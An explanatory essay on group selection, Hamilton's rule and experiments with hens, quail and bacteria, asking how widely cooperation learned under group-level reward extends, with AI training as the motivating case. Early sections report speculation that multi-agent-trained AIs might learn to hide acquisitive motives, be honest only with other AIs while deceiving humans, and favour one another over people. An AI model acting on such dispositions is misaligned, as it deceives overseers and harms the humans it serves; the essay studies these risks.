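# Scope of cooperation and value generalization in agents trained under group-level selection

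## The question and the evolutionary ideas behind it

Group-level selection copies or reinforces behaviour according to how well a whole group does. A breeder uses it by keeping the offspring of the most productive cage of hens, regardless of which hen laid the most. An AI developer does something similar by training several programs together and rewarding them all for a joint result. Biologists have argued about this kind of selection since Darwin, mostly because it could explain altruism, since members of a successful group may help one another to their own disadvantage. AI researchers want to know how far that helpfulness extends. Agents that learned to help their teammates might help only those teammates, or every copy of themselves, or AI systems in general, or people too.

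Reinforcement learning is a common way of training AI systems. An agent (a program that takes actions) tries things out in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make the behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely. The developer chooses the reward but does not specify the agent's motives, which develop from whatever behaviour the reward strengthens. Two agents with the same score may have reached it in different ways.

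Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, addressed the problem in a 2020 series of blog posts, *Shaping safer goals*, and warned that all of its proposals were speculative brainstorming. In one post, *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo supposed that general intelligence might emerge among many agents in a rich simulated world, roughly as it had among humans. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food will compete for it. To gather more, they may work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions, even though none of those skills is directly rewarded. Ngo expected motives to develop in the same indirect way. An agent that had always benefited from hoarding resources might still want them when given its first real task, and a little extra training might only teach it to hide this. Ngo suggested introducing human instructions into the simulated world early, giving large rewards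 for obeying them, and making them conflict with whatever the agents already wanted.

A follow-up post proposed changing the structure of the training. A planner agent holds detailed instructions for a task. A worker agent earns the same reward but hears only short commands, so it does well only by attending to the planner. Each worker would train with many planners so that it doesn't overfit to one. Ngo noted that the workers might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents and still not want to obey humans, who are very different. A reader of *Multi-agent safety* had raised a related difficulty. If agents obey a voice from the sky, any agent can gain by climbing a tree and shouting for food, so the others learn to distrust every instruction that lacks the exact format of a human one. The format would then serve as a recognition cue, a perceptible sign that an agent uses to decide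 whom to treat as its own.

In the comments on a post that Ngo published in January 2021, one reader noted that honesty, like deceit, evolved in humans living among other humans, and found this somewhat reassuring. Another replied that honesty evolved within groups, which benefited from ways to make commitments and discourage lying. This reader argued that agents that develop together might face the same pressure to be honest with each other, but would face no such pressure in their dealings with humans, and would very likely gain more by deceiving humans than by being honest with them. The first reader asked whether this meant that AIs might evolve to be honest only with other AIs, but got no direct answer there.

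The *unit of selection* is the thing whose success decides which behaviour spreads: an individual, a team, a colony, a society or a whole AI model. The *scale of competition* is how widely agents compete for the same places or rewards, whether within one group or across the whole population. The *scope of cooperation* is the set of agents that an agent will help at a cost to itself, and an *outsider* is an agent that was not in the group whose success counted. *Value generalization* is the way a disposition learned in training extends to agents and situations that training did not contain. If an agent meets only teammates during training, "help whoever is nearby" and "help my team" earn the same reward. The two dispositions lead to different behaviour only when the agent meets an outsider.

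### Hamilton's rule

A reader in the honesty exchange had quoted a passage by the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who imagined a rare gene that makes its bearer jump into a river to save a drowning child, with a one in ten chance of drowning. If the child is the bearer's own, or a brother or sister, there is an even chance that the child also carries the gene, so rescues save five copies of the gene for every one lost. For a nephew or a grandchild, the ratio is two and a half to one. For a first cousin, the gain is very slight, and for a first cousin once removed, the population is more likely to lose the gene than to gain it.

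W. D. Hamilton turned this reasoning into a general condition in the 1960s. Help that costs its giver *c* in fitness and brings its receiver *b* will spread when

rb > c

Fitness here means the number of offspring, and *r* is relatedness, or how much more likely than chance the receiver is to carry the same disposition as the giver. In Haldane's river example, *b* is one life and *c* is a tenth of a life, so *r* has to exceed one tenth. It does for a sibling (one half), a nephew (one quarter) and a first cousin (one eighth), but not for a cousin once removed (one sixteenth).

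Family is the most common source of relatedness, but not the only one. In the modern form of the rule, *r* is the slope from regressing the partner's disposition on one's own across the population, so anything that makes helpers more likely to interact with each other raises it. It is negative when an agent's partners resemble it less than a random member of the population does.

### Selection between groups and within them

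George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published in 1970 an equation that splits evolutionary change into its parts. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢΔzᵢ)

The left side is the change from one generation to the next in the average of some character *z*, such as the tendency to help. On the right, *zᵢ* is the value of *z* in individual *i*, and *wᵢ* is that individual's fitness divided by the population's average. The covariance defines selection and is positive when individuals with more of the character leave more offspring. The remaining term is the fitness-weighted average of Δzᵢ, the difference in *z* between a parent and its offspring, and is zero when offspring copy their parents exactly.

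Price's covariance divides again when individuals live in groups:

Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) = Cov(Wⱼ, Zⱼ) + E[Cov(wⱼₖ, zⱼₖ)]

The index *j* labels groups, and *k* labels individuals within a group. *Wⱼ* and *Zⱼ* are the average fitness and average character of group *j*, while *wⱼₖ* and *zⱼₖ* are the fitness and character of its member *k*. Cov(Wⱼ, Zⱼ) is between-group selection, and it is positive when groups with more helpers have higher average fitness. E[Cov(wⱼₖ, zⱼₖ)] is within-group selection, the covariance between helping and fitness inside each group, averaged over all groups. It is usually negative when helping lowers the helper's own fitness, because free riders benefit from help without giving any.

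All of this is true by definition, and critics have compared the equation to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation specifies what must be counted, but it does not predict who will win in any particular case.

### Two groups of ten

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson gave a numerical example in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. Their model, reprinted in Gildenhuys (2003), *The Evolution of Altruism*, has two groups of 100, one with 20 altruists and one with 80. The altruists' share falls within each group, yet it rises from 50% to 51.6% in the whole population.

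A smaller version with two groups of ten is easier to check by hand. One group has eight helpers and the other has two. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10. Each helper loses 1 unit of fitness to provide a benefit of 5, which the other nine members of its group share equally.

| | Group with eight helpers | Group with two helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring of each helper | 10 − 1 + 5 × 7/9 = 12.89 | 10 − 1 + 5 × 1/9 = 9.56 |
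| Offspring of each non-helper | 10 + 5 × 8/9 = 14.44 | 10 + 5 × 2/9 = 11.11 |
| Offspring of the whole group | 132 | 108 |
| Helpers' share before | 80% | 20% |
| Helpers' share after | 78.1% | 17.7% |

Within each group, a helper has 1.56 fewer offspring than a non-helper, because helping reduces its own offspring by 1 and it gets no share of the benefit it provides. But the group with more helpers produces 132 offspring, compared with 108 in the other group. About 122 of the 240 total offspring are helpers, which raises the proportion of helpers from 50% to 50.9%. In Price's terms, between-group selection added 3.0 percentage points and within-group selection subtracted 2.1.

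Helpers gain overall only because the groups are uneven. If each group had five helpers and nothing else changed, the helpers' share would fall to 46.8%. Even when helpers gain overall in one round, their share still falls within every group. In Sober and Wilson's model, the groups merge into one population after each round, and new groups form with a new uneven mix. Helpers keep gaining only if this mixing and regrouping continues.

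### Whether kin selection and group selection differ

Biologists long treated kin selection and group selection as rival explanations of altruism. Kin selection explains altruism by the benefit to a helper's relatives, who gain more than the helper loses and tend to carry the same gene. Group selection explains it by the faster growth of groups with more helpers. Gardner concludes that the decades-long dispute had little substance, because both explanations start from the same covariance and divide it differently. Most theorists who have worked through the mathematics agree.

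In the two groups of ten, for example, 64.4% of an average helper's nine companions are helpers, compared with 35.6% for an average non-helper. The difference, 0.29, is the relatedness, *r*. With *b* at 5 and *c* at 1, *rb* is 1.44, which exceeds the cost, so helpers spread under Hamilton's rule. Multiplying the surplus of 0.44 by the variance of the trait (0.25) and dividing by the average fitness (12) gives a rise of 0.9 percentage points. This is the same result as before, but the calculation doesn't refer to groups.

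Some of the objections concern causes. Gildenhuys points out that Sober and Wilson call group selection a force, but their calculation includes no value for group fitness and adds up the offspring of helpers and non-helpers separately. On this reading, helpers do well because they are mostly grouped with other helpers, and nothing acts on the group as such. The objection to the word "force" is fair, but it doesn't change the 51.6% figure.

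The economist Matthijs van Veelen makes a more technical objection. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), he denies both that all group selection is kin selection and that Hamilton's rule always gets the direction of selection right. The disagreement depends largely on how *b* and *c* are defined. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, a review, explains that van Veelen and colleagues took them to be the actual payoffs of an act, in which case the rule can fail when payoffs do not simply add up. Defenders of the rule take them to be regression coefficients fitted to the observed outcomes. The same review reports that the ant biologists Edward O. Wilson and Bert Hölldobler object instead to the broad, statistical definition of relatedness. If relatedness covers only family, kin selection becomes a special case of group selection.

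*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) is the most recent attempt to settle the debate. When *b* and *c* are regression coefficients, the classical rule always predicts the direction of selection correctly, but so do infinitely many other rules derived from the same algebra, including one that ignores social effects altogether. The useful rule is the one whose *b* and *c* stay constant as the population changes. If each act of help has a fixed effect, that is the classical rule. If there is an extra benefit when both partners help, the condition needs another benefit term with its own relatedness, which depends on how common helpers already are. Much teamwork is like this, since many tasks fail unless everyone does their part. In such cases, *rb* > *c* helps identify what matters but is a poor formula for calculations with measured payoffs.

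Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote in 2010 that Hamilton's rule almost never holds, and more than a hundred biologists signed a reply the next year. *The inclusive fitness controversy* eases the dispute somewhat by distinguishing kin selection, a process that happens in nature regardless of how theorists describe it, from the equations used to model it. The rival accounts agree on the main point about who receives help, which is that costly help spreads when enough of it reaches others with the same disposition.

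### Where the rivals come from

So far, every offspring in the example has competed with every other. If each group is instead cut back to ten, offspring compete only within their own group. The group that produced 132 and the group that produced 108 each send ten into the next generation, so between-group selection drops to zero. Helpers make up 78.1% of one group and 17.7% of the other, an average of 47.9%, so the same help to the same companions now puts them at a disadvantage.

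Platt and Bever (2009), in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation*, define the scale of competition as the spatial scale over which competitive interactions affect an individual's fitness, and compare it with the scale over which individuals cooperate. Help rarely evolves when group size is fixed and cooperation extends as far as competition or further. Platt and Bever use Hamilton's example of siblings in one womb, who are close relatives but draw on a fixed supply from their mother, so whatever one gives up goes to a direct rival. High relatedness is not enough for help to evolve there, and in some mammals and birds, siblings in the same womb or nest attack one another.

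The biologist Peter Taylor modelled two opposing effects of limited dispersal. Offspring tend to stay near their birthplace, so neighbours are often kin, which favours helping. But the same neighbours compete for a fixed number of breeding sites, which penalises it. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* recounts that in the simplest version of the model, these effects cancel exactly, so how far the young disperse makes no difference to altruism. Help then spreads only if the giver's own share of the benefit exceeds what it loses by helping, so the help is hardly altruistic. Platt and Bever add an important exception. If cooperation raises the number of individuals that a place can support, a helpful group can grow even where competition is local, which removes part of the penalty.

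Hamilton's rule can account for all this by measuring relatedness against an agent's competitors instead of the whole population. In the groups cut back to ten, a helper always has one fewer helper among its nine companions than a non-helper in the same group. Relatedness is therefore −1/9, and no benefit can make *rb* exceed a positive cost. But a harmful act that costs the actor 1 would spread if it cost the actor's companions more than 9 in total, because the average rival would then lose more than the actor. Biologists call this kind of costly harm spite, and Gardner and West show in *Spite and the scale of competition* that local competition favours it. In *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans*, West, Gardner and colleagues extended the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, and found that local competition also weakens selection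 for cooperation between people who are not related.

### What the arithmetic predicts for outsiders

In the version where everyone competes with everyone, the helpers could instead help the other group. Each still gives up 1 to provide 5, but the ten members of the other group share the 5. The eight helpers in one group now mostly benefit the eight non-helpers in the other, and the helpers' share of the population drops from 50% to 44.2%, the worst result so far. If each helper instead gives up 1 to destroy 5 in the other group, their share rises to 52.9%, so harming outsiders benefits helpers more than helping companions did.

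That last result depends on having only two groups. With four groups, two of each kind, and the same damage spread over all thirty outsiders, the aggressors fall to 48.6%. Attacking one rival also benefits all the others, which give up nothing, so the attacker gets a smaller share of the gain as the number of groups grows. Helping outsiders still loses with four groups. With very many groups, relatedness to a random outsider is close to zero, and an agent that helps or harms outsiders loses *c* for almost no return.

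Competition between groups should therefore favor helping members of one's own group but not outsiders. It may even favor harming outsiders, especially when there are few rival groups and one group's loss is another's gain. If competition moves inside the group, members should stop helping even each other. The prediction does not cover help that an outsider will repay, because the helper loses nothing overall.

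Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, applied the same logic to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Humans share almost nothing heritable with AI systems, so kin selection would make those systems favour one another. (The paper prints the inequality in Hamilton's condition backwards, but this does not affect the conclusion.) Hendrycks writes that group selection promotes "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness", as in chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and treat other troops without mercy. The argument is theoretical and involves no trained agents. It assumes that AI systems would see one another as their group and people as outsiders. Hendrycks says this depends on whether humans add something to a group, since groups of AIs and humans would otherwise lose to groups of AIs alone.

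The arithmetic also can't predict how an agent will treat somebody new, because it only shows which dispositions selection favors among the agents that took part. An agent whose rule was to help whoever is nearby would help a stranger to its own disadvantage, even though selection had never rewarded that. An agent that relied on a cue to recognize teammates might refuse to help a real teammate whose messages came in the wrong format. Either result would count against the idea that the unit of selection and the scale of competition are enough to predict the scope of cooperation. Ngo guessed that an agent's partners during learning also make a difference, and that humans would probably feel more broadly altruistic today if they had evolved in frequent cooperation with many other species.

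## Hens bred by the cage and bacteria that share iron

Animal breeders and microbiologists can test parts of this arithmetic directly, because they decide which animals or cells found the next generation. In 1982, William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began choosing which laying hens to breed by the output of their whole cage. In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling published an experiment on bacteria in which they controlled both how related the cells in a test tube were and how widely the cells competed.

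### Selecting hens by the cage

Commercial laying hens usually live several to a cage, and they peck one another, sometimes fatally. Producers trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage, but trimming causes pain. Breeders moved their test birds into single cages because nobody can tell which hen in a shared cage laid which egg. In a 2016 interview with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who co-wrote *Unto Others*, Muir recalled that the breeders then made little progress. He blamed competition between cagemates, which breeders can't observe when each hen lives alone.

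In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) started with a line of White Leghorns. He housed each rooster's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on its cage's performance. The cages held nine birds each, according to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, and Muir left their beaks intact. He also kept an unselected control line, housed one bird to a cage, with about the same number of breeders.

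| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

In generation 6, mortality was 9.1% in the control line, whose hens had no companions to peck them. The selected hens died no more often, even though they lived crowded together and had sharp beaks. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir more than anything else in the experiment.

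Eggs per hen housed is an average over every bird that entered the cage, including those that died early. Most of the gain came from longer survival, which roughly doubled the figure, while faster laying added about another 30%.

One weakness of the 1996 comparison is that the control hens lived alone. Their death rate is a useful benchmark, but it doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in the shared cages by generation 6. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later test that put both lines in the same cages, twelve birds to a cage, with intact beaks and full light. By 58 weeks of age, 54% of the control hens and 20% of the selected hens had died. The effect of selection is still large, but smaller than in the earlier figures.

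### The best individual layers

The same test included a third line, which a commercial company had bred for individual output. In those birds, mortality reached 89%.

A popular account of Muir's work gives these hens a different history. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Wilson describes two breeding methods, one using the best hen from each cage and the other using all the hens from the best cages. A 2015 TED talk by the management writer Margaret Heffernan made the story famous as a warning against "superchickens". In Purdue Alumnus' retelling, *Down with the Pecking Order*, six of nine elite hens died and the other three were pecked bare. Muir told the magazine that Heffernan had given the name "superchickens" to the wrong birds, because the super breed is the one whose hens all get along.

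Muir's cage-selected and control lines both came from commercial Dekalb stock, which the company continued to breed for productivity in single-bird cages. No line in the published comparison was bred by picking the best hen from each shared cage. About 20 years after taking the first sample, the Purdue researchers took another from the commercial line and compared all three lines. When the hens lived alone, the commercial birds laid the most eggs, followed by the cage-selected birds and then the controls. In twelve-bird cages, the cage-selected birds laid the most.

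This difference in design changes which behaviour the breeder rewards. If a breeder picks the best hen in each shared cage, hens compete with their cage-mates, and one can win by injuring the others or keeping them from the food, so selection directly favours harm. A hen caged alone has nobody to harm and cannot gain this way. Yet the commercial hens killed one another more often than the controls did.

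The geneticist Bruce Griffing had worked out in the 1960s how this could happen. A gene can affect both its bearer's output and the output of nearby animals. If genes that raise the first tend to lower the second, selecting the most productive individuals will reduce their neighbours' output, even if the breeder only observes each animal alone. The hens fit this account, but a single commercial line is weak evidence for the size of the effect, since the breeding company may have changed other things over two decades. The hens also show that a disposition towards others can change a good deal even when animals are selected in isolation.

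### Cages full of sisters

The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* described the birds in each of Muir's cages as half-sisters, so kin selection and group selection acted together from the start. A hen that left her cagemates alone spared birds likely to share her genes, and Muir selected cages by their total output.

Housing families together also made the cages more different from one another. If relatedness within a cage is *r* and the cage holds *n* birds, the genetic variance among cage averages, as a fraction of the variance among individual birds, is

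(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

This is 1/9 for nine unrelated birds and 1/3 for nine half-sisters, whose *r* is one quarter. Muir therefore had three times as much genetic variance among cages to select on as he would have had with unrelated birds. The family cages increased the between-group term in Price's equation, so the speed of the result is weak evidence of what rewarding a group of unrelated birds would have achieved.

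Muir, Bijma and Schinckel later bred quail for their weight at 43 days, keeping sixteen birds in each cage (*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, 2013). In one population, all the birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other no two did. The populations were otherwise bred the same way, and a bird that died before weighing, usually from fighting or cannibalism, counted as zero.

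Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones, too little to distinguish from no change. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism in the later rounds were 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. However, family housing also introduced some group selection. The breeding method estimated each bird's merit partly from its relatives' records, and when those relatives shared its cage, the estimate also reflected how the whole cage had done. The experiment shows that relatedness and group selection together work much better than individual selection among unrelated birds, but not how much each contributed.

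Group selection can have an effect even when the groups are not families. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes early experiments by Michael Wade on flour beetles. Wade put beetles into groups at random and selected whole groups for large or small populations. Population size responded in both directions, while selection on individuals had no such effect. Muir was less optimistic about livestock. He told Wilson that group selection with randomly formed groups "does not work very well", but at least does not make things worse.

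Wade's beetle experiment also shows that selecting groups need not make their members kinder. ScienceBlog reports that the beetles in the lines bred for small populations evolved to eat eggs within their own groups, which kept the groups small. Muir got peaceful hens because he scored cages on survival and egg production, and pecking lowers both. Both experimenters selected groups, but whether the members benefited depended on which trait was measured.

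### Sharing iron in a test tube

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a bacterium that can infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. It needs iron to grow, but most of the available iron is insoluble or bound to the host's proteins. The cells release molecules called siderophores, which bind the iron in a form that bacteria can absorb. Making siderophores takes energy, but a cell that makes none can still use those its neighbours release. Biologists call such a cell a cheat.

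Griffin, West and Buckling compared a normal strain with a mutant that did not make pyoverdin, the bacterium's main siderophore. Pyoverdin is green, so they could tell the two strains apart by the colour of their colonies. They first checked that making pyoverdin slowed a bacterium's own growth but helped its neighbours. The mutants outgrew the producers when iron was plentiful. When iron was scarce, cultures containing producers grew denser than cultures without them, and mutants grew better alongside producers than alone.

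The main experiment had four treatments, each with four replicate populations of twelve tubes. Every population began with equal numbers of producers and cheats. For high relatedness, the researchers started each tube from a single clone, so half the tubes held only producers and half held only cheats. For low relatedness, they started each tube from two clones, which in the first round were a producer and a cheat. Relatedness here refers only to siderophore production.

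The researchers set the scale of competition by how they chose colonies after 24 hours of growth. For global competition, they mixed the contents of all twelve tubes and drew colonies at random, so a tube that had grown more supplied more of the next round. For local competition, they took equal numbers of colonies from every tube, however well it had grown. They ran six rounds, or about 42 bacterial generations.

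Producers did better when relatedness was high and when competition was global. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local. Together, these three effects explained 94% of the variation in the final share of producers. Griffin and colleagues reported that producers increased significantly in one treatment and cheats in two, with no significant change in the fourth.

| Final share of producers (50% at the start) | Global competition | Local competition |
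|---|---|---|
| High relatedness (one clone per tube) | Above 50% | About 50% |
| Low relatedness (two clones per tube) | Below 50% | Below 50% |

The statistics imply that the increase occurred under high relatedness and global competition. The other three entries follow from the design. When each tube holds one clone and contributes equally, neither type can gain on the other, so the share should stay level. Cheats must then have gained in both treatments with two clones per tube.

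### Why local competition cancels help to kin

Suppose a tube of producers grows to 300 million cells and a tube of cheats grows to 100 million. If the researcher pools the tubes and samples at random, 75% of the next generation will be producers. If the researcher instead takes the same number of colonies from each tube, 50% will be producers, and their extra growth gives them no advantage. The same was true of the two groups of ten once each shrank back to its original size.

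Producers do even worse in a mixed tube, where cheats outcompete them. Under global competition, but not local competition, a tube that happens to receive two producer clones can make up some of this loss by outgrowing the others.

The evolutionary theorist Steven Frank had added a term for this to the theory of kin selection. His parameter *a* is the proportion of competition that is local, and runs from 0 to 1. In a simple model of a shared resource, the fitness of a cell that puts a fraction *y* of its effort into cooperation is

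w = [(1 − y) / (1 − Y)] × Y / [aY + (1 − a)ȳ]

Here *Y* is the average cooperation in the cell's group and *ȳ* is the average in the whole population. The term in the first brackets is the cell's share of the group's growth, which is larger if the cell contributes less than its companions. The next term, *Y*, represents how well the group grows, which is then divided by the growth of its competitors.

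If all competition is local, *a* is 1 and the divisor is simply *Y*. The group's success cancels out, and all that remains is the cell's share, which it can only increase by cooperating less. For other values of *a*, evolution settles at a level of cooperation of

y* = r(1 − a) / (1 − ar)

With fully global competition, this equals *r*, so a relatedness of 0.75 gives a cooperation level of 0.75 and a relatedness of 0.25 gives 0.25. When half of competition is local, the levels drop to 0.60 and 0.14. At 90% local they are 0.23 and 0.03, and at 100% both are zero. As cooperation falls, the gap between close and distant relatives also shrinks, which is the interaction Griffin and colleagues found in their tubes.

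In most natural populations, competition is partly local and partly wider. Bacteria in an infected patient compete mainly with their neighbours, but the strains that spread to new patients compete more widely. Griffin and colleagues suggested that a disease-control programme that reduced transmission, without changing relatedness much, would make competition more local and so select for less siderophore production. Since siderophores help the bacteria grow inside a host, the infection might become milder.

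How much a cell loses by helping also matters. Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, found that siderophore producers became more common as resources became more plentiful. The same happened in another bacterium that cooperates by building biofilms, the layers in which cells live together. The researchers had expected this because a well-fed cell loses less by contributing. Relatedness and the scale of competition alone would not predict this effect.

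### Whom the hens and the bacteria helped

Muir's experiment measured how hens treated cage-mates from their own line. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compared the behaviour of the selected, control and commercial hens, but each cage held birds of only one stock. The scope of the hens' cooperation was therefore not measured, because a hen that had stopped pecking only her sisters would have behaved the same as one that had stopped pecking only familiar birds or one that had stopped pecking altogether.

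There is a little evidence about unfamiliar companions. In *Neuroendocrine regulation of social stress in two genetic lines*, Fahey disrupted cages of eight hens by moving two of them every week. The cage-selected line still had lower mortality and better feathers than the commercial line, so its good behaviour probably did not depend on a settled group of cagemates. The experiment did not test whether hens treat birds of another line differently from their own. Muir and colleagues also mention preliminary observations that the selected hens got along better in large floor pens, which are quite unlike the cages in which Muir had bred them.

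The closest thing to a test with outsiders is an anecdote about pigs. Muir told Wilson that Newsham Hybrids, a pig-breeding company, had used group selection with great success until it was taken over by new owners, who discarded the lines as "a bunch of pacifists" that got beaten up when mixed with other pigs. If the story is right, the pigs showed restraint towards strangers even when it harmed them, which competition between groups should not favour. But the story is second-hand and includes no numbers, and the owners might have mistaken pigs that fought back and lost for pacifists.

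It is also unclear how much the hens sacrificed, since the selected hens laid more eggs than the controls even when each lived alone. Muir may have bred mostly an absence of harm, and a well-fed hen gives up little by not harming others. That restraint would be easier to extend to strangers than help that required a sacrifice, but only a mixed cage could show whether the hens do extend it.

The bacteria had even less control over which cells they helped. A cell releases its siderophores into the surrounding liquid, where any nearby cell with a matching receptor can absorb them. Niehus and colleagues (2017) explain that cells of one strain have matching siderophores and receptors, which restricts the benefit roughly to that strain, much as a recognition cue would. But a mutant that stops making siderophores and keeps the receptor still gets the iron, as the cheats in the experiment did. Selection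 in the tubes changed how many cells helped, but the receptor and the wall of the tube still determined which cells received the help, and neither changed during the experiment.

Bacteria that cooperate with each other can harm their host. Harrison, Browning and colleagues infected insects with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and found that siderophore producers killed their hosts faster than cheats did. The harm was a by-product of the producers' faster growth, not of any disposition to attack outsiders.

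## When a group becomes one organism, and when ants lose the boundary

The selected hens still laid their own eggs, and each bacterium in the test tubes still divided on its own. In a few lineages, cooperation went so far that the members of a group could no longer reproduce outside it. The cells of an animal's body descend from ancestors that lived alone, but a liver cell's genes now reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm.

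When a group becomes one organism, biologists call the change a major transition. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry popularized the idea in a 1995 book that listed the main examples. Genes joined into genomes, simple cells merged into the complex cells of plants and animals, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies whose workers rarely or never breed. Each time, things that had reproduced separately became parts of something larger, which then became the unit of selection.

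West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for such a transition. The members must depend on each other to reproduce, so that they can do so only as part of the group, and there must be so little conflict among them that biologists can treat the group as a single organism. A honeybee colony meets both conditions. The slimy films that *Pseudomonas* bacteria build meet neither, because the cells can live alone and cheats can spread among them. West and colleagues argue that humans also meet neither. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, does count human societies with language as a major transition, because they cooperate on a large scale without being families.

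### What removes conflict inside a group

Every animal body begins as one cell. All its later cells descend from that one and carry the same genes, apart from new mutations, so a skin cell loses nothing in evolutionary terms by supporting the egg cells. West and colleagues report that permanent bodies have evolved only in lineages whose daughter cells stay together after dividing. Slime moulds form a body by gathering cells that had been living separately, and they have evolved only temporary bodies, even though the cells can be close relatives.

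For insects, the equivalent of the single cell is a queen who mates with one male for life. A young insect can stay and help its mother raise *B* more offspring, or leave and raise *C* of its own. If *r*ₕ is its relatedness to the mother's offspring and *r*ₒ its relatedness to its own, a form of Hamilton's rule makes staying worthwhile when

rₕB > rₒC

With faithful parents, the mother's offspring are full siblings and both values are one half. They cancel, so the helper does best by doing whatever produces more young, which is also best for the colony. If every sibling has a different father, *r*ₕ drops to one quarter. A helper that could raise either three siblings or two offspring of its own should then leave, although the colony would do better if it stayed. A larger benefit can make staying worthwhile in a particular case, but helper and colony will always have different interests in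 some other cases. West and colleagues therefore don't think that high benefits can make up for low relatedness in a major transition. Insect colonies with specialised helpers have evolved only from monogamous or asexual ancestors, and queens that mate with several males came later.

Policing deals with conflicts that remain. Male bees, ants and wasps hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can produce sons without mating. If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is one half to her own son, three eighths to a sister's son and one quarter to a brother, which gives workers a reason to replace the queen's sons with their own. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker is related to a half-sister's son by only one eighth, less than to a brother. Honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs so efficiently that they gain little by laying them. A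 similar conflict persists in *Melipona* bees, where between 5% and 14% of individuals in a colony compete to become queens, which is mostly a waste.

Division of labour then makes the group hard to leave. Specialising is advantageous when a task becomes more efficient the more effort goes into it, or when two tasks interfere with each other. In some colonial algae, small cells beat their tails to keep the colony afloat while large cells reproduce. Higher termites are so specialised that the queen can't rear her young and the workers can't reproduce.

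Unrelated organisms can also have aligned interests if they reproduce together. The mitochondria that power animal cells descend from bacteria unrelated to their host. They pass from parent to offspring inside the host's cells, so they can multiply in the long run only if the host does. Partners that have to find each other again in each generation don't depend on each other's reproduction in this way, and often rely on sanctions instead. Legumes give more resources to root bacteria that cooperate more, and some squid expel luminous bacteria that fail to glow.

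According to West and colleagues, kin recognition within the group played little part in most of these transitions. In a body grown from one cell, or a family with one mother and one father, everyone nearby is equally closely related, so an individual can help any of them without mistakenly helping a non-relative, as long as no outsiders get in.

### Cheats that became seeds

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, tried to produce the early stages of such a transition in the laboratory with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a relative of the iron-sharing bacterium. In a still glass vial, the cells soon use up the oxygen in the broth. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders then appear, which make so much glue that their daughter cells stick together and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's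 growth. Smooth mutants that have stopped making it still get the oxygen, and they multiply until the mat falls apart.

A mat has no offspring, so at first selection cannot act at the level of mats. The researchers proposed using the cheats, which are smooth cells, as seeds. Smooth cells can leave a mat, and if some of their descendants mutate back to the wrinkly type, those descendants can build a new mat.

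Each generation began with a single wrinkly type in a fresh vial. After six days the researchers checked that the mat was intact, looked for smooth cells and moved those to another vial. Three days later they looked for wrinkly cells and picked one colony of the most common kind to start the next generation. A line died if its mat collapsed or if either type failed to appear. In a first attempt, all 120 lines had died by the sixth generation, mostly because they produced no smooth cells in time.

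For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 sets of eight. Whenever a line died, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same set. About five lines in each set died per generation, so a line that completed the cycle reliably could soon fill its set. Cells still competed inside each mat, dividing about once an hour, but now lines also competed with each other on a nine-day cycle. Another 120 lines went through the same routine, except that the researchers discarded the cheats and started both vials with wrinkly cells.

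| After ten generations | Cheats used as seeds | Cheats discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a line at leaving new mats | Rose | Rose |
| Number of cells in a mat | Fell | Rose |
| Tendency of wrinkly cells to produce smooth ones | Rose | Fell |

When the researchers discarded the cheats, the better lines were those with more competitive cells. In the treatment where cheats seeded new mats, the lines improved even though their mats held fewer cells, and how dependably a line could switch from wrinkly to smooth predicted its success. Both treatments had the same unit of selection and the same scale of competition, so the difference came from how the mats reproduced.

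In the most successful line, the researchers traced the switching to a damaged DNA repair gene. The damage made copying errors common wherever the DNA repeats the letter G, including a run of seven Gs in a gene that controls the glue. Gaining a G turned the gene off, and losing it turned the gene back on. This switch arose in one line and spread to all eight in its set. When the researchers restored the repair gene, switching became slow and unreliable.

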